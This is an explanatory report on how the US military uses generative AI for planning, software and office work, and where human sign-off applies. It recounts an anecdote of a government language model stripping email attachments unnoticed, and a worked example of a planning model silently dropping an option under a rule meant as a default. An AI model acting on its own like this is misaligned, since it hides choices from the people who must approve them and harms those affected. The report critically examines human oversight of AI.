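# AI in military planning and software work, and where human approval is required

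## What staff planning, military software and sign-off are

Armed forces now use generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, to help plan operations and write the programs that units rely on. Both kinds of work had approval rules long before these tools existed. In the US armed forces, someone else must approve a staff officer's plan before it takes effect and, normally, a programmer's new code before it goes onto a military network. That person must be able to refuse. A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, without which a plan, document or code change may not take effect.

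Suppose a staff officer has two days to get her brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, across a river. She gives a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) the orders from higher headquarters, the road network and a list of vehicles, and asks for three ways to make the move. A minute later, it produces three options, each with a route, a timetable and a paragraph on risk. Her commander must give approval several times, the last by signing the order.

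Suppose a programmer maintains the screen that shows a targeting team where enemy and friendly units are. Its users complain that old reports look the same as fresh ones, so he asks a model for code that fades any symbol whose last report is more than ten minutes old. The code runs and looks right. Several people share the approval, none of whom commands the unit that will rely on the screen. Another engineer accepts the code, testers accept the behaviour, and a security official accepts the risk of running the system.

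In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division describe an exercise in which they talked through an operation for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed them. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order. Programmers can use the same family of models. *Enhancing Military Decision Making with Generative AI* (2026), from NATO's command and control centre (NATO C2COE), lists code among the models' outputs, alongside text, images and video.

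### From mission to order

US Army staffs plan in seven steps, known as the military decision-making process. *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders, lays out the steps and draws on the Army's 2014 staff manual. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that manual's planning chapters.

The process begins when the unit receives a mission from a higher headquarters. The staff gathers that headquarters' order, maps and its running estimates, which are each section's continuously updated picture of its field. The commander decides how much time to spend and which steps to shorten. There is no plan to approve yet, but this decision limits how much checking anyone can do later.

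In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order from higher headquarters requires, explicitly or implicitly, what it rules out, which forces are available and what the staff must assume. The staff then proposes a problem statement and a short mission statement that sets out who will do what, when, where and why. The commander approves both, as well as a list of the facts he will need for the decisions he expects to face. He also issues guidance, and may exclude options he would never accept. Meanwhile, the commander is supposed to analyse the mission himself so that he can judge the staff's work quickly. If he doesn't, he has only the briefing to rely on, whether a person or software wrote it.

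Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate ways of carrying out the mission. Each must be feasible with the available time and resources, acceptable in its risks, suited to the commander's intent, complete, and substantially different from the others. The commander then selects or amends the ones that deserve further work. If the commander rejects them all, the staff starts again.

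The officer with the language model seems most likely to fail the test of difference, since a model can return one idea in three wordings. Human staffs fail it too. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns them against building one good option among several throwaways, and Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, writes that staffs have grown used to doing this. Brender, a retired major who taught the process, argues that the losing options can become branch plans, ready for a change of circumstances, or deception plans, which an enemy will find believable because they could have worked. Three near-copies provide neither, and they give the commander no real choice about which plan to sign.

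The fourth step is a war game. The staff plays through each option as a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction, while the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. Participants examine decisive details such as movement rates and the length of vehicle columns. The Center for Army Lessons Learned tells them not to defend an option merely because they developed it. They may be less tempted to defend an option that a model developed, but there may also be nobody present who can explain why the model chose a particular route.

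The staff then compare the options against criteria that they ideally set during mission analysis, before anyone had a favourite. Brender would use the gravest risks as the criteria. In his example, artillery could suppress enemy air defences for sixty minutes and a deception for only thirty, so artillery scores better on that risk. He weights risks to the mission above risks to the force and picks the option with the least total risk, provided the input data are good.

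At the sixth step, the commander chooses one of the options or again rejects them all. If he alters an option or substitutes his own, the staff war-games the new version before he decides. He also states how much risk he will accept, but if that risk could endanger the mission of the commander above him, that commander must approve it.

The last step is to produce the order. Staff sections write their annexes, and the executive officer and the operations officer check that the whole order is consistent and fits the higher commander's intent. The commander signs the original, or an authorized representative signs it "For the Commander", and the headquarters keeps the signed copy as the historical record.

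The work behind that signature can differ greatly. The officers of the 101st Airborne had already worked through their ideas aloud when the tool wrote them up. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates the courses of action itself. The commander signs at the same point in both cases, but with COA-GPT he depends much more on the war game and his own analysis. Both suffer when time is short. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reports that hurried units often leave out steps, and that most trainers think this does more harm than good. *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning* (Kuczynski, 2023) adds that staffs do better in exercises when they have practised the process beforehand. Faster drafting could give staffs time for a proper war game, but it could also lead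 them to think they no longer need one.

### From a code change to a working system

Military software used to arrive in large batches, years apart. *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), a guide from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, explains how to deliver it instead in small increments over many short cycles, while keeping the security risk acceptable throughout. The office is part of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration now calls the Department of War. With short cycles, approvers have far more changes to review, but each is smaller and easier to read.

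The programmer's change to the targeting screen would typically go through six stages. He writes it, or has a model write it, on a separate copy of the code, in a system that records who changed each line. A second engineer reviews the change and can send it back. Many teams set the system to block any change that only its author has approved.

Testing overlaps with review. An automated pipeline is a chain of programs that starts whenever someone submits a change. It builds the software, runs the tests, scans for known security holes and halts the change if any step fails. It can catch only the faults that somebody thought to write a check for. For example, position reports might carry Greenwich time while the new code compares them with the local clock. Every test would pass on a machine set to Greenwich time, but at a base five hours behind, the code would treat a fresh report as five hours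 in the future and keep a stale symbol bright for more than five hours. A reviewer who knows the data feed might see this at once, but one who checks only that the code is tidy would probably miss it.

Once the change passes, an engineer merges it into the main version. The system also needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it on a military network. The official reads a file containing the security plan, the assessors' findings and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, but does not read the code. He or she then grants the authorization, attaches conditions or refuses. Traditionally an authorization lasts up to three years, and small changes inside an authorized system do not need a new one. Under the newer "continuous" form, the official approves the team's pipeline and its monitoring, and individual releases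 then need no separate decision. In both forms the official is judging security. The testers and users decide whether ten minutes is the right age for a symbol to fade and whether the clock is right.

The final stage is deployment, when the new version reaches the machines people use. It often goes to a few machines first so that engineers can withdraw it if something breaks.

How strictly a team must follow each stage varies. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering distinguishes mandatory policy from advisory guidance, and says that revisions between 2018 and 2022 left more decisions to individual programmes. Requirements are also stricter where a failure could do more harm. A 2026 Pentagon software instruction specifically addresses human approval of AI-written code.

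### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program that calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. To answer a request, the model computes a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers makes the replies more useful and more often correct.

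Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe such systems as largely probabilistic pattern-matching that gives the appearance of intelligence. That probably understates what the newest models can do, but it helps explain why fluent output can be wrong. A model produces true and false sentences by the same calculation, so fluent writing is no evidence that a plan is sound.

In the river crossing example, a column of 600 vehicles spaced 100 metres apart is about 60 kilometres long, so at 30 kilometres an hour it takes two hours to pass any point. A timetable that sends a second column down the same road one hour later is impossible, even if it reads well. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) used a system named Donovan as their case and criticised current tools for lacking the computational and geospatial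 reasoning needed for this check. Their criticism dates from December 2025 and may not apply to newer tools, some of which hand the arithmetic to ordinary software. Correct arithmetic still won't make the timetable workable if a bridge fell yesterday and nobody gave the model that report.

An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal, often using other software. An agent can open code files, edit them, run the tests, revise the code after a failure and submit the result, whereas a plain chatbot returns code for the programmer to paste in. Testing and revising along the way removes some errors, but a person may see only the end of a long chain of choices. The brigade officer's model is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends but does not act itself. An agent that she permitted to send movement instructions to the battalions would not be a decision-support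 system.

### Four meanings of "human in the loop"

Officials and suppliers often assure people that there is a "human in the loop". The phrase can describe four arrangements, which differ in the protection they offer.

A person may do the work with the machine as an aid, as the officers of the 101st did when they talked through their operation. Or the machine may do the work and a person may review it, which means checking the output for mistakes. Review alone does not prevent a plan from going ahead. If an analyst reads the three courses of action and sends comments, and the plan goes ahead whatever she writes, she has reviewed it but nobody has signed it off.

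A step counts as approval if a person can refuse and nothing happens until they decide. Approval does not guarantee review, because a busy commander can sign something without reading it. Even a careful reader can have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led them to reject it.

In the fourth arrangement, monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Approval requires a person to agree before anything happens, but a monitored system goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so the person has to notice a problem in time. An engineer who lets the pipeline deploy changes automatically and watches the error reports is monitoring. That is reasonable for the layout of an office form, but it is a poor safeguard for the fading symbols, because using the wrong clock raises no error. The first sign of trouble might be a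 strike on a position that the enemy left hours earlier.

### What command responsibility adds

A commander's approval carries a responsibility that an engineer's does not. In the US Army, commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They can delegate authority to the staff, but not this responsibility. If the columns jam at the bridge, the brigade commander cannot pass the blame to the officer who typed the request, or to the model, which the Army cannot discipline.

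Lawyers also use "command responsibility" for a narrower doctrine in the law of war. A commander can be criminally liable for war crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita's conviction on a version of this doctrine. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, contains a later version. The doctrine presupposes subordinates who commit crimes. It is hard to apply when the fault began in software, because a program is not a subordinate and an honest mistake is not usually a crime.

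Responsibility for the targeting screen is harder to place. The reviewer is responsible for the code, and the authorizing official for the security risk. The commander whose unit uses the screen is responsible for what his soldiers do with it, although he did not approve the change and has probably never heard of it. He can have his soldiers check the symbols against radio reports, or refuse to use the system at all. But because he cannot inspect the code, his trust in the screen depends largely on other people's approvals.

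## AI for administrative work in the Pentagon

Since 9 December 2025, the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel have had access to GenAI.mil, an AI website that can help with administrative writing. Most of them never sign an operation order or approve a change to military software, but many write job descriptions, budget notes and reports. On the day the site opened, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens. People in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then confirmed that the site was real and that he expected everyone to log in and start using it immediately.

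### How GenAI.mil and Agent Designer work

At launch the site offered one model, a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff can now get a first, second and third opinion. That may help, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, so checking the original document gives stronger evidence than agreement between models.

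GenAI.mil users can chat, upload files, search the web and return to old conversations, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The site also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the user's documents and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from documents that were not in its training data, though it can still misinterpret them. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the site, announced that a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents would also move there (CDAO, 2026).

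All three models run on unclassified networks at Impact Level 5, a security grade for cloud systems that hold controlled unclassified information. This information is not secret, but law or policy still protects it, as with a personnel file or a company's price proposal. James Mazol, a Pentagon deputy undersecretary, said in September that the newest models would also reach the secret and top-secret networks and the most restricted programmes (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

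Agent Designer, a Gemini tool on the site, lets people who cannot program build agents. In ordinary language, a user describes a recurring chore, such as turning notes from an exercise into an after-action report. A chatbot helps the user specify the task and then writes the agent, which can draw on several sources of data. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says users can share finished agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", which leaves little room for review before the agents are used.

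Her colleagues may not know what she told the agent to do. Suppose she told it to leave out any problem that the unit fixed on the spot, because her own commander finds those tedious. If another officer then used the agent to write up a series of vehicle accidents, the report would omit the quick repairs. He could read every line of the draft without noticing that they were missing.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation will require. The user is supposed to review the draft before submitting it. Staff estimates feed into operational plans, so some of this office work is already part of planning. The same official pointed to the agents' authorization to operate as a sign of rigorous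 control, but that authorization covers only security. Staff had already built more than 100,000 agents when another official said that a test team was working on how to evaluate the reliability of workflows that include AI.

Software that acts before anyone reviews its output raises a harder problem. Joe Kochan, who runs an industry consortium, gave a small example at *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), a conference at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, he said that a government office had installed a language model to meet cybersecurity rules, and that it stripped the attachments from emails to him without the senders realising. This is one man's anecdote, but it shows how an automatic step can fail when nobody has to approve it or is monitoring it.

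### How many people use it

More than a million people had used GenAI.mil within two months of its launch, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The number of users reached 1.2 million in April and 1.3 million in May.

The number of agents grew even faster. The official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer opened, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had run about eleven times. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions in a week, many of the others must have run only a few times or never. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, below the average of at least 220,000 that the total implies. Some of the early sessions were probably people trying out the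 new tool.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, almost certainly overstated daily use of GenAI.mil when he spoke at the Hudson Institute conference on 12 June. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes him as saying that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated 1.5 million as the number of daily users. Eleven days later, his department's AI office put the number of people who "have used" the site at over 1.6 million. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million had used it and that about half a million of them seemed to do so nearly every day.

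The number of prompts supports the same conclusion. CDO Magazine reported a total of more than 57 million by late May, or roughly half a million per working day since the launch. Even if each user sent only one prompt a day, at most about half a million people could have used the site on an average working day.

Michael's starting point of 80,000 users is also the number Mazol gave for people who were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, on older tools that the department had built itself. The 1,775% increase reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) may therefore compare regular users of those tools with everyone who has ever tried the new site.

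GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million total users on 2 July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), and the Pentagon was still giving 1.7 million at the end of August. Mazol repeated that figure in September. A day later, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the site, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher number. These figures conflict, because a site's weekly users cannot exceed its total users. Mazol may have been quoting an old total, or Stanley may have been counting something other than people. Half a million near-daily users seems the safest measure of how far the tool has entered ordinary work.

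### What the January 2026 strategy orders

The policy behind this growth is a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it he directs the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven projects, each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. Two concern office work. GenAI.mil is to give all three million personnel access to leading models at every classification level, and Enterprise Agents is to work out how to build and deploy agents quickly and securely. The other five cover fighting and intelligence.

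Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, far faster than the department has managed so far. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would be added to the platform, but staff could not use it there until 31 August.

Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board to speed things up by waiving any requirement not set by statute. He lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He also directs the AI office to measure how much people use each system and how much it helps the mission, and says future funding will depend mainly on those measures. Usage counts will not capture the good work an office may be doing when it discards poor AI drafts.

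Hegseth does not discuss human judgment in the public text of the memorandum, including who must review an AI output or when a person must be able to refuse one. His closest statement is about risk in general: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain more.

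Existing approval rules remain in force even if the memorandum doesn't mention them. However, Hegseth tells the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, and the board can waive the department's own requirements. A human-approval requirement is therefore much harder to remove if Congress wrote it into law than if it exists only in Pentagon policy.

### A report to Congress, from prompt to signature

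At the same June event, Michael gave the most quoted example of time saved. He imagined an employee who has to report to Congress every year and loads all the papers into the tool. In five hours, it drafts a report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". He did not name a report or a team, say how anyone had measured either number, or mention checking the draft. Taken literally, his example is about drafting, and it reads more like an illustration than a result. Rogelberg asked the Pentagon for comment and got no reply.

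When Congress writes a reporting requirement into a defence bill, the department assigns it to an office. A staff member uploads last year's report, the budget tables and the latest programme updates to an AI model and asks for a draft that answers each point in the law. The model produces one within minutes. Someone must then check the figures against their sources and make sure the draft answers this year's question. Lawyers, budget staff and the offices that supplied the data will usually want to comment. Finally, a senior official approves the report by signing it, and the department sends it to the congressional committees.

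If the draft contains 150 figures and it takes four minutes to trace each one to its source, checking them all takes ten hours, twice Michael's total for the whole report. Some errors may also look right to the official who signs. If last year's report gave 40 aircraft delivered, a later correction reduced the number to 34, and the model uses the older figure, he may find it reassuring because he remembers it from last year. A human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic only by going back to the papers, which is a good part of the work the tool was supposed to save, though The Next Web's article treats such work as fairly low in risk because a reviewer can catch these errors.

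According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, and about a week later the team told him the result was its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. The number of hours worked is also unclear, though two people working on it full-time for a week would have spent about 80. Glassman said "cold, hard metrics" would not necessarily exist for all such gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors.

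That comparison seems too generous to the Pentagon. Nobody could easily rerun a 1970s office with word processors, but an office today could give the same report to two teams, one with the tool and one without, log drafting and checking hours separately, and have a third team count the errors. Suitable reports would not be hard to find, since Congress required about 1,400 from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, by the official count that Rogelberg cites. If each took 195 fewer hours, the department would save the equivalent of about 130 full-time jobs, which would surely justify the cost of a trial.

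Later claims are a little more specific. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That 85% drop is easier to believe than one of 97.5%, although it too comes from the team that built the tool.

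### Contracts and personnel decisions

A report to Congress informs a decision that others will make, while a contract award or a dismissal directly changes someone's legal position. US law assigns acts like awards and dismissals to particular people.

Generally, only a contracting officer can commit the government to a contract, and only within the limits of a written warrant. Stanley has mentioned a pilot programme that uses AI to speed up defence contracting. A model could summarise the bids, compare them with the published criteria and draft the reasons for choosing one, but the award would still need the officer's signature. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which reviews whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the stated criteria. The officer would therefore need to be able to explain why one bid scored lower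 than another, even if a model wrote the score.

Personnel work ranges from routine forms to dismissals. Michael gave drafting a job description as an example of a simple use of GenAI.mil. Normally a supervisor certifies that the description is accurate, and a personnel official certifies the pay grade based on it. Before removing most tenured civil servants for misconduct, an agency must give written notice with reasons, let the employee answer, and issue a written decision. A model can draft the notice. But if it also drafts the decision before the employee has answered, the official who signs it has not really made the decision, and an appeal could reveal that.

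Requiring an official's sign-off guards against wrongful approvals, but it does not catch cases that software filters out before an official sees them. Army recruiters can ask a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. An official with the power to grant waivers still decides on each request. If the chatbot wrongly suggests that no waiver is available, however, the recruiter may send the applicant home without submitting a request.

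### Classification and the October 2026 pilot

In original classification, an official decides for the first time that a category of information needs protection, at what level and for how long. In derivative classification, staff mark new documents according to existing decisions. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, reserves original classification for the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. Far more people can do derivative classification, and it accounts for most classification.

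On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an "automated security classification capability", to begin on a small scale within six months. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) draws the case for the pilot from an August notice to industry, in which officials complained that hundreds of original classifiers were working with outdated programs, made many errors and often classified too much. The officials also put the backlog of paper documents at about 140 million pages.

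If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants ACME to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. He may mean only a reliable place to look up what officials have decided, which would mostly help the people who mark documents. But DefenseScoop reported the phrase alongside the fact that designated human officials have historically made these decisions, which suggests that the software might take over some of the deciding. As long as the 2009 order stands, ACME may propose a classification and draft the reasons, but an authorized official has to make the decision.

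Even in the narrower role, an automated system could spread mistakes quickly, because one wrong rule could affect every document of a given type, while an official who misjudges a document exposes only that one. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification and that most information is probably not very sensitive. He also worried that the system might release something sensitive without anyone noticing, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several harmless releases.

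GenAI.mil could produce the same effect inside the Pentagon. In MeriTalk's report on the Army's tools, Garrett Lee, an executive at the software company Broadcom, describes a hypothetical user who gives a model maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment information, each properly protected, and asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days. The model's answer is an assessment of military weakness that none of the documents contained. On an unclassified network, that answer might need to be marked secret, but no official would know there was a classification decision to make.

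### Inherently governmental functions

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. This includes work that requires discretion in using government authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. Federal procurement rules have long listed examples, such as awarding contracts, selecting people for federal jobs and commanding military forces. Gathering information and advising officials are not inherently governmental functions.

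Congress and the procurement regulators had contractors in mind, but read literally, the definition would also keep software from making these decisions, since a program is not a federal employee. The 1998 law requires agencies to list the activities that private firms could perform, and the procurement rules forbid agencies to hire firms for work reserved for federal employees. An agency that buys a software licence can argue that it has hired nobody to do this work and that its own employees are doing it with a better tool. That argument is quite strong for a spreadsheet but weaker for an agent that ranks bids and sends out the award notice, especially if a company runs that agent for the government as a service.

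Using AI for drafting is easier to defend, because a draft looks like advice. But a draft that an official signs unchanged can raise the same concern that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy raised about contractors in 2011. Its guidance warned agencies about contractors whose work comes so close to the final product that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. To check for this with AI drafts, one could ask how often the official changes or rejects them, whether she had time to read the underlying papers, and whether she could defend the result without the model's text in front of her.

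No one is clearly required to ask those questions about software, so the category limits software mainly by analogy. Firmer limits come from narrower rules that name who must act, such as those on a contracting officer's warrant or an original classifier's written authority. These rules apply whatever tool produced the draft, but they require only that the named person make the decision, and they set few requirements for how closely that person must read the draft.

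## AI in operational planning

Commanders who approve a plan see only a small part of the material behind it, because their staff condense the reports and drop the weaker ideas before the briefing. Software now does some of this work faster than anyone can follow, so commanders may never hear about some of the choices that their staff used to argue over in front of them.

### The main US systems

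In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for planning large operations. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), it was to start at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific (the latter now called Pacific Command), which plan campaigns across whole regions. DefenseScoop (2025) lists its main parts as Scale AI's agents, the Lattice software platform from the defence company Anduril, and language models from Microsoft. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, the agents "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action".

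Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, is older and much more widely used. It brings data from many sources together on one screen and lets staff move from spotting a possible target to choosing a weapon without changing programs. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

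On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding and a permanent place in the Pentagon's plans. When he gave the order, US forces had been using Maven in a war with Iran for nine days. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance, as Bloomberg (2026) reported.

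The Army is developing Next-Generation Command and Control for its divisions. It is meant to replace separate systems for maps, artillery, intelligence and supply with applications that share the same data. A planner could then work from current fuel levels rather than a spreadsheet from the night before, but a wrong entry would also reach every application at once.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, goes further towards automation. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War says it does not select or strike targets autonomously. Still, an agent that picks a few reports out of thousands and builds options from them narrows the commander's choice. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports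 continuing concerns about the power of such agents and how to govern them.

### What reaches the planner at each step

Mission analysis begins with a great deal of reading. A language model can reduce a long order and a day's intelligence reports to two pages of tasks, limits and enemy positions. The summary leaves out whatever the model treated as minor, such as a source's doubts, a disagreement between analysts or the date of a photograph. The officer using it can open the originals, but she will probably do so only if something in the summary looks odd. A line such as "The bridge carries 60 tonnes" gives her no reason to check, even if the last survey was seven years ago.

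In Maven, computer-vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with yellow boxes, according to CSIS. An analyst has a fair chance of noticing that a farm truck has been boxed by mistake, but a busy analyst has little reason to search outside the boxes for a missile launcher that the model missed.

A model can draft the first courses of action for a staff to consider. The Army's research laboratory showed this in 2024 with COA-GPT, which used OpenAI's models. Researchers gave the models a written mission and details of the forces and terrain in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted for military experiments. The models produced plans within seconds and revised them when a person asked. Their plans scored better than those of the other AI programs in the test but lost more friendly units. Those models are now long out of date, and a small battle in a game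 is much simpler than a brigade operation.

The laboratory has since turned COA-GPT into a test bed with swappable parts. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, leaders at several levels can now draw on a shared map to show the agents what they want. That should help, because a phrase like "secure the east bank" could mean a line of outposts or a single strongpoint. The staff still receives only a handful of candidate plans. It does not see plans the model never produced or those it rejected for breaking a rule, and the rejected plans leave a record only if the designers keep one.

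Next, agents could test the courses of action in simulation. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Scale AI's Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, agents can build in hours a scenario that traditionally takes specialists weeks to code. The planner might then receive a line such as "succeeds in 82% of 2,000 runs" without seeing the runs or most of the assumptions behind them. If the simulated enemy always defends the river, the runs don't show what happens when the enemy withdraws and shells the bridge later.

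In a staff war game, the officer who plays the enemy can do something nobody expected. The staff also learn the weak points of their plan by losing, which they can't do by reading a score. But no staff could work through 2,000 combinations of delay, breakdown and bad luck. It may be best to use the overnight runs to find the 360 combinations in which the plan failed, then war-game a few of those by hand.

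Scale AI's description of the human role has shifted. When the company won the contract, it promised that its agents would work "always under human oversight", according to GovConWire's *Meet Thunderforge*. Ten months later, Tadross and Jonker described a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". "On the loop" usually means that a human monitors the system rather than approving its actions.

A Maven user can select a target that AI has detected and compare the available ways of striking it, for instance by how long each would take. The best option depends on the criterion used. Suppose an aircraft could strike in six minutes with a large bomb and a drone in fourteen with a small one. Ranking by speed would put the aircraft first, but ranking by danger to the houses next door would put the drone first. Unless the screen shows how the software weighted speed and danger, a user who accepts the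 top-ranked option is relying on someone else's judgment of which matters more.

The same problem arises outside targeting. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* proposes decision-support tools for resupplying artillery units with ammunition. A tool that minimises driving time may send every truck down the same road, which leaves them all exposed if the enemy finds the route.

Finally, a model can draft the order. The commander receives a consistent document in the right format, but it mostly omits the reasons behind each sentence. Small changes in wording can matter. In US Army orders, an "on-order" mission will happen at a time still to be set, while a "be-prepared" mission might never happen. If the draft confuses the two, a battalion may save fuel for a move that nobody intends, or have none for a move that is certain. Either wording reads equally well, so the executive officer has to compare the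 draft with what the commander decided.

### Three options and a discarded fourth

A brigade has to move 600 vehicles across a river and has ten hours of darkness. Its staff officer asks a model for ways to cross, and the model simulates four. Using the main bridge takes eight hours, and enemy artillery destroys 12 vehicles on average. Using the main bridge and a ford together takes six hours, with average losses of 15 vehicles. A floating bridge upstream takes nine hours, with 10 lost. An old railway bridge downstream takes eleven hours, but only 3 are lost because few enemy guns can reach it.

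The officer wrote in her request that the whole brigade must cross in darkness, so the model drops the railway bridge and presents the other three options. The commander questions all three, watches the staff war-game them, chooses the floating bridge and signs the order.

The commander has approved the floating bridge, including its route, its timetable and the expected loss of ten vehicles, in preference to the two alternatives he saw. He is responsible for the result, whatever the software left out. But neither he nor anyone else decided that an hour of daylight is worse than losing seven more vehicles. The officer wrote the darkness rule as a sensible default, and the model applied it as an absolute limit.

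If the commander had seen the railway bridge, he could have asked whether everyone had to cross that night. The bridge passes about 55 vehicles an hour, so 545 could cross before dawn while 55 supply trucks waited for the next evening. He could also have asked for smoke to cover the last hour, or rejected the bridge, perhaps because his engineers didn't trust it. In each case, the person with authority over the decision would have made it.

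A human staff could have rejected the railway bridge option just as easily, but someone at the briefing would probably have known about it, and the commander could have asked what else the staff had considered. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that today's command staffs are too slow and should be smaller and rely more on AI. A smaller staff would also have fewer people who remember rejected options.

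In this case, an easy fix would be for the tool to add one line to the briefing: "Rejected: railway bridge, 3 vehicles lost, one hour over the limit." If it had rejected thousands of options, it could list only those that narrowly broke a single rule. The commander could also approve the rejection rules during mission analysis, when he already tells the staff which options he would never accept. His approval would then also cover the tool's rejections, at least those he could foresee from the rules.

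### Tests against human planners

The main public claim about Thunderforge's performance comes from its supplier. According to *Media Monitor*, independent testers found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. Scale AI's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same figure to all "strategic and operational planning time", which is a much bigger claim. If mission analysis takes three-tenths of the planning time, doing it in 36% less time saves about 11% of the total. The testers are unnamed, and it is hard to give the result much weight without knowing how many teams took part or how their work was scored.

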